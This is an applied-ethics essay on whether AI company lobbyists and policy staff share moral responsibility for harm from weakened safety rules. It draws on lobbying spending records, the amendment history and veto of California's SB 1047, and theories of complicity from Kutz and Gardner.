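# The moral responsibility of AI company lobbyists and policy staff for weakening safety regulation

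## What AI company policy staff do, and the rules they have fought over

AI companies employ people to influence the laws that govern AI. Some of these people have worked against safety rules, which are enacted or proposed laws meant to reduce serious harm from AI systems by requiring testing, disclosure or audits, or by imposing liability. Whether they share moral responsibility for harm that a rule might have prevented is a question in applied ethics that draws on the theory of complicity and the professional ethics of lobbying. In the simplest case, an engineer builds a system, a colleague in the policy office persuades a legislature not to regulate it, and the system goes on to hurt people. The question is what the colleague is responsible for, given that she neither wrote the code nor voted on the law.

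A policy staffer's moral responsibility depends partly on what she did, which the word "lobbyist" describes only loosely. "Policy staff" is a broader term for employees or paid agents of an AI company who try to influence law, whether or not they ever meet a legislator.

### The jobs and what they produce

*The Law and Ethics of K Street* (Ostas, 2007) describes paid lobbying as the work of a team. The lobbyist proper is the "contact person", who maintains trusting relationships with officials. A strategist coordinates the campaign, a lawyer analyses and drafts bills, an organiser handles mass mailings and fund-raising, and a media specialist runs the advertising. AI companies use different job titles but divide the work in much the same way.

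The head of global affairs leads a company's policy staff, sets its position and presents it to the most senior officials. At OpenAI this is Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House aide who joined in August 2024. Lehane was at the White House in March 2025 to discuss a memo of OpenAI's priorities, including overriding state AI laws, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government. The job is mostly strategy. When Congress did not act, Lehane turned to what he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules, creating a national standard in practice.

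Registered lobbyists meet with lawmakers and government officials. Ostas explains that the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication about public policy with a legislator, a legislator's staff or an executive-branch official. These contacts trigger the duty to register. The employer must also disclose any "lobbying activity," which is work in support of a contact. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met with members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials about export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

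State policy managers do similar work in state capitals, where they may testify at committee hearings and negotiate the wording of amendments. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI hired three people for state policy in September 2026. Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers who had led Amazon's policy work in New York, took the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who came from Meta and had worked for the Republican speaker of the Georgia House, took the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who had more than twenty years of experience in cybersecurity and public policy, took state cyber defence. Curi adds that OpenAI had already "successfully influenced" the AI transparency laws of California and New York. Revolving Door Project calls the same influence a "watering down". Both descriptions could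 be true of the same edits, since a law that is weaker than its first draft can still be stronger than no law at all.

Policy researchers write the analysis that everyone else draws on, including briefing memos, comment letters to agencies and sometimes the text of an amendment. Their share of the work may be growing. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) describes the next stage of AI regulation as proceeding "through committees, consultations and comment periods", all of which require written material. A researcher can shape a rule without making a lobbying contact as the law defines it. Ostas points to a related gap in the rules on officials who leave government. During a cooling-off period, the law barred them from certain contacts with former colleagues but let them direct the strategy while someone else made the calls. Disclosure law applies to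 conversations with officials, but moral responsibility may extend to people who never take part in them.

Outside consultants sell access and expertise to individual clients. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* found small new firms among the leading players, including one led by a former Google antitrust counsel and another led by a retired Virginia congressman. Trade associations pool the efforts of many companies and produce coalition letters and joint positions, which let a member oppose a bill without putting its own name first. TechNet and NetChoice lobby in Washington, and OpenAI and Apple are partner companies of a third association, Chamber of Progress. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to engage governments on AI policy, but the group did not plan to lobby when it was founded, according to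 Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

### Spending and staff

The firmest figures on lobbying spending come from federal disclosure filings. For July to September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each company's highest quarter so far (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News), which relays a report by The Verge, gives the same amounts, rounded. Meta spent $5.9 million, more than the three combined (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

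The figures for the two earlier quarters come from Issue One, a bipartisan political reform group that reviews the filings. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) covers the first, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers the second.

| Federal lobbying in 2026, $ million | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
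|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The first two columns add up to $2.22 million for OpenAI and $3.53 million for Anthropic, matching the half-year totals PYMNTS cites from the Financial Times. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $5.3 million for the second quarter, and Microsoft reported about $3 million. The specialist AI developers still spend less than the older technology companies, but they started very recently, and OpenAI first spent more than $1 million in a quarter this year.

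*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the investigative arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, a total that has been widely repeated. The three amounts in the filings sum to $5.79 million, which is the safer figure. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the other two under the definition in the lobbying law. That makes Nvidia's spending hard to compare with the others', but it doesn't explain why the total is higher than the sum of the filings. The total may count fees to outside firms twice, since they appear in both the client's report and the firm's own. This is a guess, though there is a similar gap in Nvidia's total for 2025, where the lower figure is again safer. Infobae gives $6 million and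 *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives $4.9 million.

Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 in the first, or about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress. Alphabet paid for 111 of them and Meta for 86. Thirty-one of the 324 worked for private firms that represented two or more of the six companies. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found that OpenAI had 3 lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

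These numbers cover only federal lobbying. They exclude donations to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Issue One's Michael Beckel told Munis in April that major AI players had put almost $200 million into such groups for the 2026 midterms. Spending is also a poor measure of effect, and state lobbying is cheap by comparison. Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI disclosed nearly $140,000 in New York across 2025, less than a tenth of what it spent in Washington in the third quarter of 2026 alone, yet New York is one of the two states whose law the company is credited with shaping.

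Federal lobbying filings name the bills and the offices contacted, but they do not record which side the company took. Anthropic's latest filing lists AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, chip export controls and a bill on who pays for data-centre electricity. OpenAI's includes cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Some of this lobbying could strengthen safety rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but POGO's own article notes that some companies favour more oversight.

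AI companies have taken very different positions on bills in Illinois. In April 2026, Munis reported, OpenAI was supporting a bill that would shield developers of the most capable models from lawsuits if a model killed or badly hurt at least 100 people, or did over $1 billion of damage to property. Anthropic was backing a different bill, SB3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would set up an incident reporting system. A month later, according to Revolving Door Project, OpenAI endorsed an Illinois measure that follows the language of the California and New York laws. A person's employer is therefore a bad guide to whether her work weakened regulation, which depends on the bill and often on when she worked on it.

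### Three disputes

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

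In the European Union, the argument was over foundation models, which are large models usable for many tasks. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to have the AI Act impose binding duties on developers of these models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, and the French developer Mistral argued publicly against regulating the models themselves. The Act that entered into force in August 2024 kept binding duties for developers of these models, called general-purpose AI models in the Act, and reserved the heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk.

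The third dispute, which is still open, is over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have opposed state regulation, arguing that a patchwork of laws would make compliance difficult. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December President Trump signed an order that aims to limit state AI laws. As of July 2026, Congress had still not passed the ban the companies wanted, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

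Opponents of these rules had substantive arguments against them. Those arguments matter morally as well as for policy, because blocking a rule can make someone partly responsible for harm only if the rule would have prevented some of that harm.

### Causing, being to blame and being complicit

In ordinary speech, the word "responsible" combines several ideas. Suppose a guest gets drunk at a party and the host puts the guest's car keys in a drawer. A friend who has watched the guest drink all evening fetches the keys and gives them to him. The guest drives off, finds that a road crew has closed the main road, takes a side street and hits a cyclist.

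Causal responsibility is the simplest of these ideas. A person has it when her act is one of the causes of the harm. The driver and the friend both have it. The road crew also has it in a weak sense, because the car would have been on another street without the closure, though nobody would blame the crew.

People are blameworthy for an act if others may fairly hold it against them. Usually the act must have been wrong or careless, and they must have had some awareness of the risk, or should have had it, and a real chance to act otherwise. The driver and the friend meet these conditions, but the crew does not. If the friend had honestly and reasonably believed that the guest was drinking alcohol-free beer, he would still have been a cause of the collision but hardly to blame for it. If the street had been empty, the friend would have caused no injury, but he would still have been wrong to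 hand a drunk man his keys.

A person is complicit when they bear responsibility for someone else's wrong because they contributed to it or took part in it. The guest did wrong by driving drunk, and the friend is partly responsible for that wrong because he knowingly helped. The road crew also contributed causally, but it is not complicit.

The same distinctions apply to policy staff. An employee whose careful and truthful memo helps defeat a rule may cause harm without deserving blame, while one who deceives a legislator to kill a rule, and fails, deserves blame even though she caused no harm. Complicity also requires that somebody else did wrong, and with AI it is not always obvious who did. The company may have released a system it had reason to think dangerous, or legislators may have voted carelessly. If the developer and the legislators all acted reasonably on what they knew, the lobbyist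 has no wrong to be complicit in, and any charge against her has to rest on her own conduct.

A company's responsibility is separate from that of its individual employees. The company adopts a position, pays for the campaign and files the disclosure in its own name, and it can owe compensation or a change of course as a company, but this doesn't settle what any one employee deserves. Suppose a developer decides to oppose an audit bill against the advice of its own policy researcher, who then drafts the opposition letter as instructed. The head of global affairs chose the position. The researcher knew the most about the risk and argued for the other side. An outside consultant booked the meetings and may have read only the summary. They differ in what they knew, what they decided and what they could have refused, so dividing the company's blame by the number of staff would give the wrong answer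 for each. Judging individuals by their clients is especially unreliable for the 31 lobbyists whose firms represent two or more of the big six, because a client's position is weak evidence even of what these lobbyists believe.

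## What counts as weakening a safety rule: the case of California's SB 1047

To accuse someone of weakening a safety rule is to claim that the rule ended up less protective than some baseline. People who argue about lobbying often have different baselines in mind.

Suppose a town has no law on fencing swimming pools. A councillor proposes requiring two-metre fences and monthly inspections. A pool company's lobbyist persuades her to settle for 1.5 metres and one inspection a year. The council passes that version, though it would have rejected the original. Child-safety researchers think that height hardly matters above 1.2 metres and that the town needs self-closing gates, which neither version required.

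Compared with existing law, the lobbyist's version was stronger, since the town had no fence rule before. Compared with the bill as introduced, it was weaker. Compared with what would have happened without her, it was stronger, because the council would have passed nothing. A fourth possible baseline is the rule with the best reasons behind it, counting costs as well as risks. Both versions fall short of that rule on gates, but the half metre she bargained away was no loss.

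Existing law is the easiest baseline to establish, but it is too lenient, because a lobbyist who blocks every safety bill leaves the law unchanged and so never counts as weakening it. The bill as introduced is easy to check, but it is an arbitrary baseline, because a legislator can include demands that she expects to trade away. The bill that would have passed without the lobbyist matters most for judging harm, because it shows what difference the lobbyist made, but nobody can observe it. The best justified rule matters most for judging blame, but it is also the most disputed, because a company that opposes a rule will nearly always claim it is a bad one.

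### What SB 1047 required

The text that both houses eventually passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the main computing threshold, so the bill was aimed at models that did not exist yet.

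SB 1047 targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be criminal if a person did them. The bill also covered other harms of comparable gravity.

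SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft and misuse before training it, be able to shut down everything under their control, and write a safety and security protocol describing how they would test the model and when they would shut it down. Before release, they would have had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and install safeguards. The bill would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and barred developers from punishing employees who took concerns to the authorities.

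The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

### How the text changed

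Some amendments made SB 1047 stricter. Under the early June 2024 text, a developer could certify before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities, and so be exempt from most of the bill's other duties. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but could not train it until it knew. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the arrangement confusing and removed the exemption, so a business group's complaint led to a stricter bill. The committee also required outside audits and replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition.

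In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. Hank Dempsey, its state and local policy lead, signed the letter. Senator Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes each change. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and presents the changes favourably, but his descriptions match the final text. The last two rows of the table list requests that Anthropic did not get.

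| Provision | Before August | Final text | Anthropic's July request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the protocol | Make the protocol's quality a factor |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only for harm or imminent threat | Narrow enforcement before harm |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no new criminal liability | Drop perjury |
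| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, under a board of nine | Abolish the division |
| Protocols | Full copy to the division | Redacted copy to the public, full copy to the Attorney General on request | Publish a redacted copy |
| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations, and penalties for auditors who lie | None |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | No duties below $10 million | $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater |
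| Uniform pricing of models and computing | Required | Gone | Remove |
| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release | Loosen |
| Harm from public information | Exempt | Exempt only if an ordinary person could reasonably find it | None |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Required | Remove |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

Several of the changes in these rows can't be classed simply as weakening or strengthening the bill. The bill had included a dedicated overseer since at least March, when the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so abolishing the division made it weaker than every earlier text. But the same amendment required the protocols to be published instead of filed with the government, and it made the audit rules binding. Journalists and rival researchers would have learned more, while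 the state would have received less by default. Even the reduced version would have added a lot to existing law, under which nobody had to publish anything.

Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" made the standard milder, but it may also have made it clearer. Investors had complained that the bill did not explain what "reasonable assurance" meant, except that it was less than certainty. Courts have applied reasonable care in negligence cases for generations. If a vague duty leads developers to waste effort or ignore it, the milder standard could be closer to the best justified rule.

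In the June text, the Attorney General could seek a court order only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text moved that condition from court orders to the percentage penalties, although Calvin notes that ordinary California law allows an injunction only against a threat of irreparable injury. A developer that never published a protocol would have faced an order to publish one, but not the percentage penalty unless the failure caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had wanted the state to keep some power over developers that published no protocol.

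Press accounts reflected the ambiguity over whether the amendments weakened the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described changes that "some believe weaken the legislation" while improving its chances in the Assembly. In *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener told Campus Technology that the amendments addressed core concerns but did not give every stakeholder everything it had asked for.

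### What the companies argued

On 21 August, six days after the amendments, two companies took very different positions on the bill in letters. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely, but argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. He said this was because weapons risks are matters of national security and because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

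Wiener answered the same day. In his office's release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. Kwon did name the safety protocols, enforcement by the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected only to a state being in charge of them. He never argued that the tests were unworkable, the penalties too high or the audits pointless, and he did not discuss the new amendments. Wiener went too far when he added that OpenAI appeared to acknowledge the core provisions as reasonable and implementable. A company that objects to a state acting at all has no need to discuss individual provisions, so leaving them out does not mean it accepts them.

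In a letter to Governor Newsom (Anthropic, 2024), chief executive Dario Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. He said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. He thought the compliance burden was feasible for companies like Anthropic, but still worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the Attorney General could seek orders before any harm had occurred. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) listed Anthropic among the bill's opponents, but neither of the company's letters supports that description.

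Google and Meta also raised concerns in letters to Wiener, according to ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on open-source work, and that it was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". If he was right, Meta could not have asked for edits as Anthropic did. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had sent the most detailed criticism of the bill on 2 August, before it was amended. The amendments addressed several of the firm's complaints, including those about perjury and about court orders to delete a model.

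### The case against the bill

The most serious worry concerned open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. A developer cannot supervise what strangers do with such a model, yet SB 1047 also made the developer responsible for many altered copies. Some of the best support for this objection came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which favoured the bill. It pointed out that responsibility passed to a fine-tuner only after 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computing in the original training threshold. OpenAI had reported, however, that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). Leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee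 wrote that it was "not clear" that guaranteeing a model's safety across the whole range was possible.

Supporters could partly answer these objections. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety, and as amended it excluded harms to which their model had not materially contributed. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, which addressed the fear of compulsory kill switches in downloaded software. The $10 million floor protected people who spent less than that on fine-tuning, but it left the original developer answerable for what they produced. A cautious company might well have stopped publishing its largest models. Whether that would have been a drawback or the purpose of the rule depends on how dangerous those models are.

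A related objection is that blame for misuse belongs to the misuser. The start-up investor Y Combinator made this objection in a letter that more than 100 start-ups signed, as Silicon Republic reported. Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already makes it a crime to build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. Anthropic replied that if a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer liable, because it had no realistic way to prevent this. An AI model, Anthropic argued, can in principle learn to refuse, so the company that trains it has a duty to look into catastrophic uses and take reasonable precautions. This reply is convincing for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, but weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

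Critics disagreed about whether the thresholds covered too much or too little. Andreessen Horowitz expected them to cover ordinary start-ups before long, since the computing used in training was growing about fourfold a year. Its evidence was weaker than it looked. The firm counted three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but those models had used that much in their first training, and that threshold applied to further training of a model that was already covered. It also cited start-ups that had raised over $100 million, which is not the same as spending that much on computing for one model. Newsom objected that the thresholds covered too little. The committee had already recognized that any fixed number would eventually be too high or too low, so an agency was to update the computing threshold from 2027, while the $100 million condition stayed in the statute.

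Supporters of the bill largely agreed with critics that, in principle, regulation should be federal. Wiener said that Congress should ideally handle the matter, but he expected it to do nothing, and he observed that by the critics' reasoning California would never have passed its data privacy law. Anthropic likewise thought that federal action might be best in theory but would come too late in practice. OpenAI predicted that the bill would cause an exodus of engineers from California. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener answered that leaving made no sense because the law would apply to any company doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz objected to this reach on constitutional grounds, arguing that the text required no connection with California at all and burdened interstate commerce, a dispute that a court would have had to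 settle.

The objection that the bill came too early has some merit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called its requirements premature and said they duplicated federal work. Anthropic gave a better reason, drawn from experience. Its leadership had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience building such models could easily prescribe the wrong precautions. Wiener regularly replied that the bill asked large developers to do the testing they had already promised to do. If so, the bill would demand less of developers but also have a smaller benefit, mostly from making those promises enforceable. In its August letter, Anthropic considered this benefit worthwhile because some companies had no safety protocol, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company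 from misleading the public about its test results.

Academics and legislators with no AI company to defend were also divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, supported it. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and that they appeased a few leading companies but did little for universities and the open-source community. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said the amendments made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still found substantial problems with its structure. A lobbyist could therefore have opposed SB 1047 for reasons other than money.

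### The veto and what followed

The Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on 28 August with 48 votes in favour (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9 (Kris Yotam's wiki, page of the same name).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost, not by actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the covered ones, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how capabilities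 were developing. Whatever influence lobbying had on him, his stated reasons differ from OpenAI's. He rejected the view that California had no role, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Taken at face value, Newsom's message argues for regulating small dangerous models and sparing harmless uses of large ones, which would mean more regulation in one respect and less in another. Supporters of the bill disputed his reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that nobody can enforce limits on how a capable system is used once it exists, so precautions must be taken during development. Calvin, in a statement published by Senator Wiener's office, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

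Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading researchers to advise the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A working group of academics and industry experts followed, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee, records that the bill had passed the Senate 37 to 0. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it that September, saying that the company had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and that AI would advance without waiting for agreement in Washington. SB 53 became California's AI transparency law. Because it relies on disclosure, it requires less of developers than SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and a shutdown capability and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. California therefore ended up with a weaker rule than the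 vetoed bill but a stronger one than it had in 2024, a year later than if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

Now that SB 53 is law, anyone who persuades Congress to override it removes a protection that Californians already have, whereas the people who fought SB 1047 left existing law unchanged.

### Opposing a bad rule, and bargaining over a mixed one

Suppose the councillor in the town with the pools had proposed that owners stretch a tarpaulin over every unattended pool, and paramedics warned that a toddler who crawled onto one would sink in it out of sight. Someone who defeated that proposal would have done nothing wrong, even if she worked for a pool company and the proposal was called a safety rule. If she had never heard of the danger and only wanted to protect sales, the town would still be better off, but she would deserve no credit and perhaps some blame for not caring. Opposing a safety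 rule is therefore wrong only if the opponent believes, or ought to believe, that the rule is better than what will take its place.

SB 1047 was a mixed bill, and much of the criticism was about particular clauses, which opponents could have asked to change. Outright opposition is easier to justify for someone who rejects the whole design, as Newsom did over size thresholds and OpenAI did over state authority. Even then, the objections have to apply to the current bill. A lobbyist who was still warning legislators about perjury charges in late August was describing an earlier version.

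A lobbyist who says she prefers federal rules to a state bill should mean it. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one backed the new federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing, one dealt with education, and none would have required a developer to test a model or publish a protocol. The realistic alternative to SB 1047 in August 2024 was therefore no binding rule, and policy staff who follow legislation for a living were well placed to know it. This does not prove that Kwon's preference for federal rules was insincere.

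Bargaining a bill down weakens it compared with the earlier text. Whether the result is weaker than the bill that would otherwise have passed depends on whether the bill needed the concession to pass. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the August changes to SB 1047 might make passage more likely. The bill received 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly, seven more than it needed, but nobody knows how many of those 48 members would have rejected the stricter version. The concessions did not win over the governor, who objected to the size threshold and to the bill's neglect of how systems are used. The amendments had not changed the main threshold or added anything about use.

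How a bargainer acts after winning concessions is a fair test of why she wanted them. Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if the legislature accepted every change, and had warned that it "may or may not" support a version with only some of them. It received roughly half and assessed the bill favourably without endorsing it. Anthropic therefore broke no promise, but Wiener had given up substantive provisions without getting its clear support.

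The requests differ too much to judge together. The uniform pricing requirement had no evident connection with preventing catastrophes, and dropping it reduced public safety little, if at all. The request to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days is harder to defend. Anthropic's reason was that a short deadline distracts the people dealing with the incident, which is a real drawback. But reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights, and 15 days is a long time for the authorities not to know about that.

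## How a lobbyist can share responsibility for harm that others cause

When a lobbyist helps defeat a safety rule, any harm that follows comes through other people's decisions. A critic who calls her complicit therefore has to say which of those people did wrong and how she contributed to it.

Joan is a policy researcher at a company that builds large AI models. A state senate is considering a bill that would require such companies to pay for an outside safety audit every year. Joan's manager wants to narrow the audit requirement and asks her for an amendment. Joan suggests deleting the requirement, the manager agrees, and she writes the amendment and a two-page memo supporting it. She has read an internal test report showing that the company's next model sometimes helps people break into hospital networks and that the engineers have no reliable fix yet. A company lobbyist takes her draft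 to a senator, who reads the memo, hears from supporters of audits and proposes the amendment. The bill passes without the audit requirement. A year later the company releases the model with the fault still in it, a criminal gang uses the model to shut down a group of hospitals, and several patients die. In this example, an auditor would have found the fault, and the company would then have delayed the release.

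### Whose wrong is it?

| Step | Who acts | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Joan, her manager, the lobbyist | Lying, or pressing for a change they should know is harmful |
| Vote | The senator and other legislators | Ignoring the evidence, or putting a donor before the public |
| No audit duty | Nobody, though the company could still hire an auditor | Nothing at this step |
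| Release | The company's executives | Releasing a model they have reason to think dangerous |
| Attack | The gang | The attack itself |

The persuasion is partly Joan's own conduct. If her part of it was wrong, she is directly responsible for it, and no theory of complicity is needed. The vote is the act closest to hers by someone outside the company, but it may not have been wrong. A senator who weighs both sides and concludes that audits cost more than they are worth has done his job, even if he is mistaken. The attack was certainly wrong, but Joan had no dealings with the gang, and whatever she contributed to the attack went through the company.

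The executives knew about the fault and went ahead with the release anyway, and the audit duty that Joan helped delete would have made that harder. The most plausible charge against her is therefore that she is complicit in a reckless release.

### Taking part in a joint act

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed his account of complicity for harms that many people produce together. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), he observes that individuals rarely make a difference to whether such harms occur. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part in the raids, which by his figure killed 35,000 civilians. The result would have been the same if any one airman had stayed home. If people are accountable only for the difference they make individually, no ordinary airman is accountable for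 the firestorm.

Kutz rejects that conclusion. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an online discussion of the book, quotes his central principle, "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate" in their wrong or in the harm they cause. The principle applies regardless of how much difference the participant made. It requires only a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something that a group is doing together. An airman who flew to Dresden had such an intention. This does not make him guilty of 35,000 murders, but according to the discussion, he has a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that somebody who stayed at home in Iowa lacks. That connection calls for regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany.

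If the joint act is the lobbying campaign, Joan took part in it, because she, her manager and the lobbyist all meant to do their share in getting the audit duty deleted. Under Kutz's principle, she is accountable for the whole campaign, including the work of colleagues she never met, even if the senator had three other drafts to choose from.

On Kutz's account, Joan also took part in the release only if the lobbying was a planned step towards it and she understood that. A general wish to help her employer succeed can't be enough, because the cook in the staff canteen has the same wish. If the company's launch schedule listed the end of the audit requirement as a step, and Joan worked from that schedule, the deletion and the launch belonged to one project and she did her part in it. If she had instead been drafting for a trade association with forty members, one of which later released a faulty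 model, the joint act she joined would have ended with the vote.

*Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) starts from Kutz's principle but widens it from intentional to knowing participation. An employee who doesn't share the company's aims but knows what her work is for would then count as complicit. So might a payroll clerk who has heard about the launch, so the wider principle needs a way to separate large contributions from trivial ones.

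Kutz's account also has trouble with people who help without joining in. His critics Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin give the example of a householder who donates money to a Boy Scout at the door, and so contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. They argue that Kutz conflates participating with contributing, and that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity. An outside consultant who drafts a clause for a fee and doesn't care what happens to it is in the householder's position. If he is complicit, it is because of what his clause helped bring about.

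### Making a difference through someone else

*Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2007) argues that anyone who is complicit in a wrong before it is done contributes causally to it. The principal commits the wrong, while the accomplice makes a difference through the principal. In Gardner's example, a parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food kills the child. A parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child does not kill the child, but may be complicit in the killing. Both parents contribute causally to the death, but the second does so through the poisoner. Joan did not release the model, so if she is responsible for the release, she is responsible as an accomplice of the people who did.

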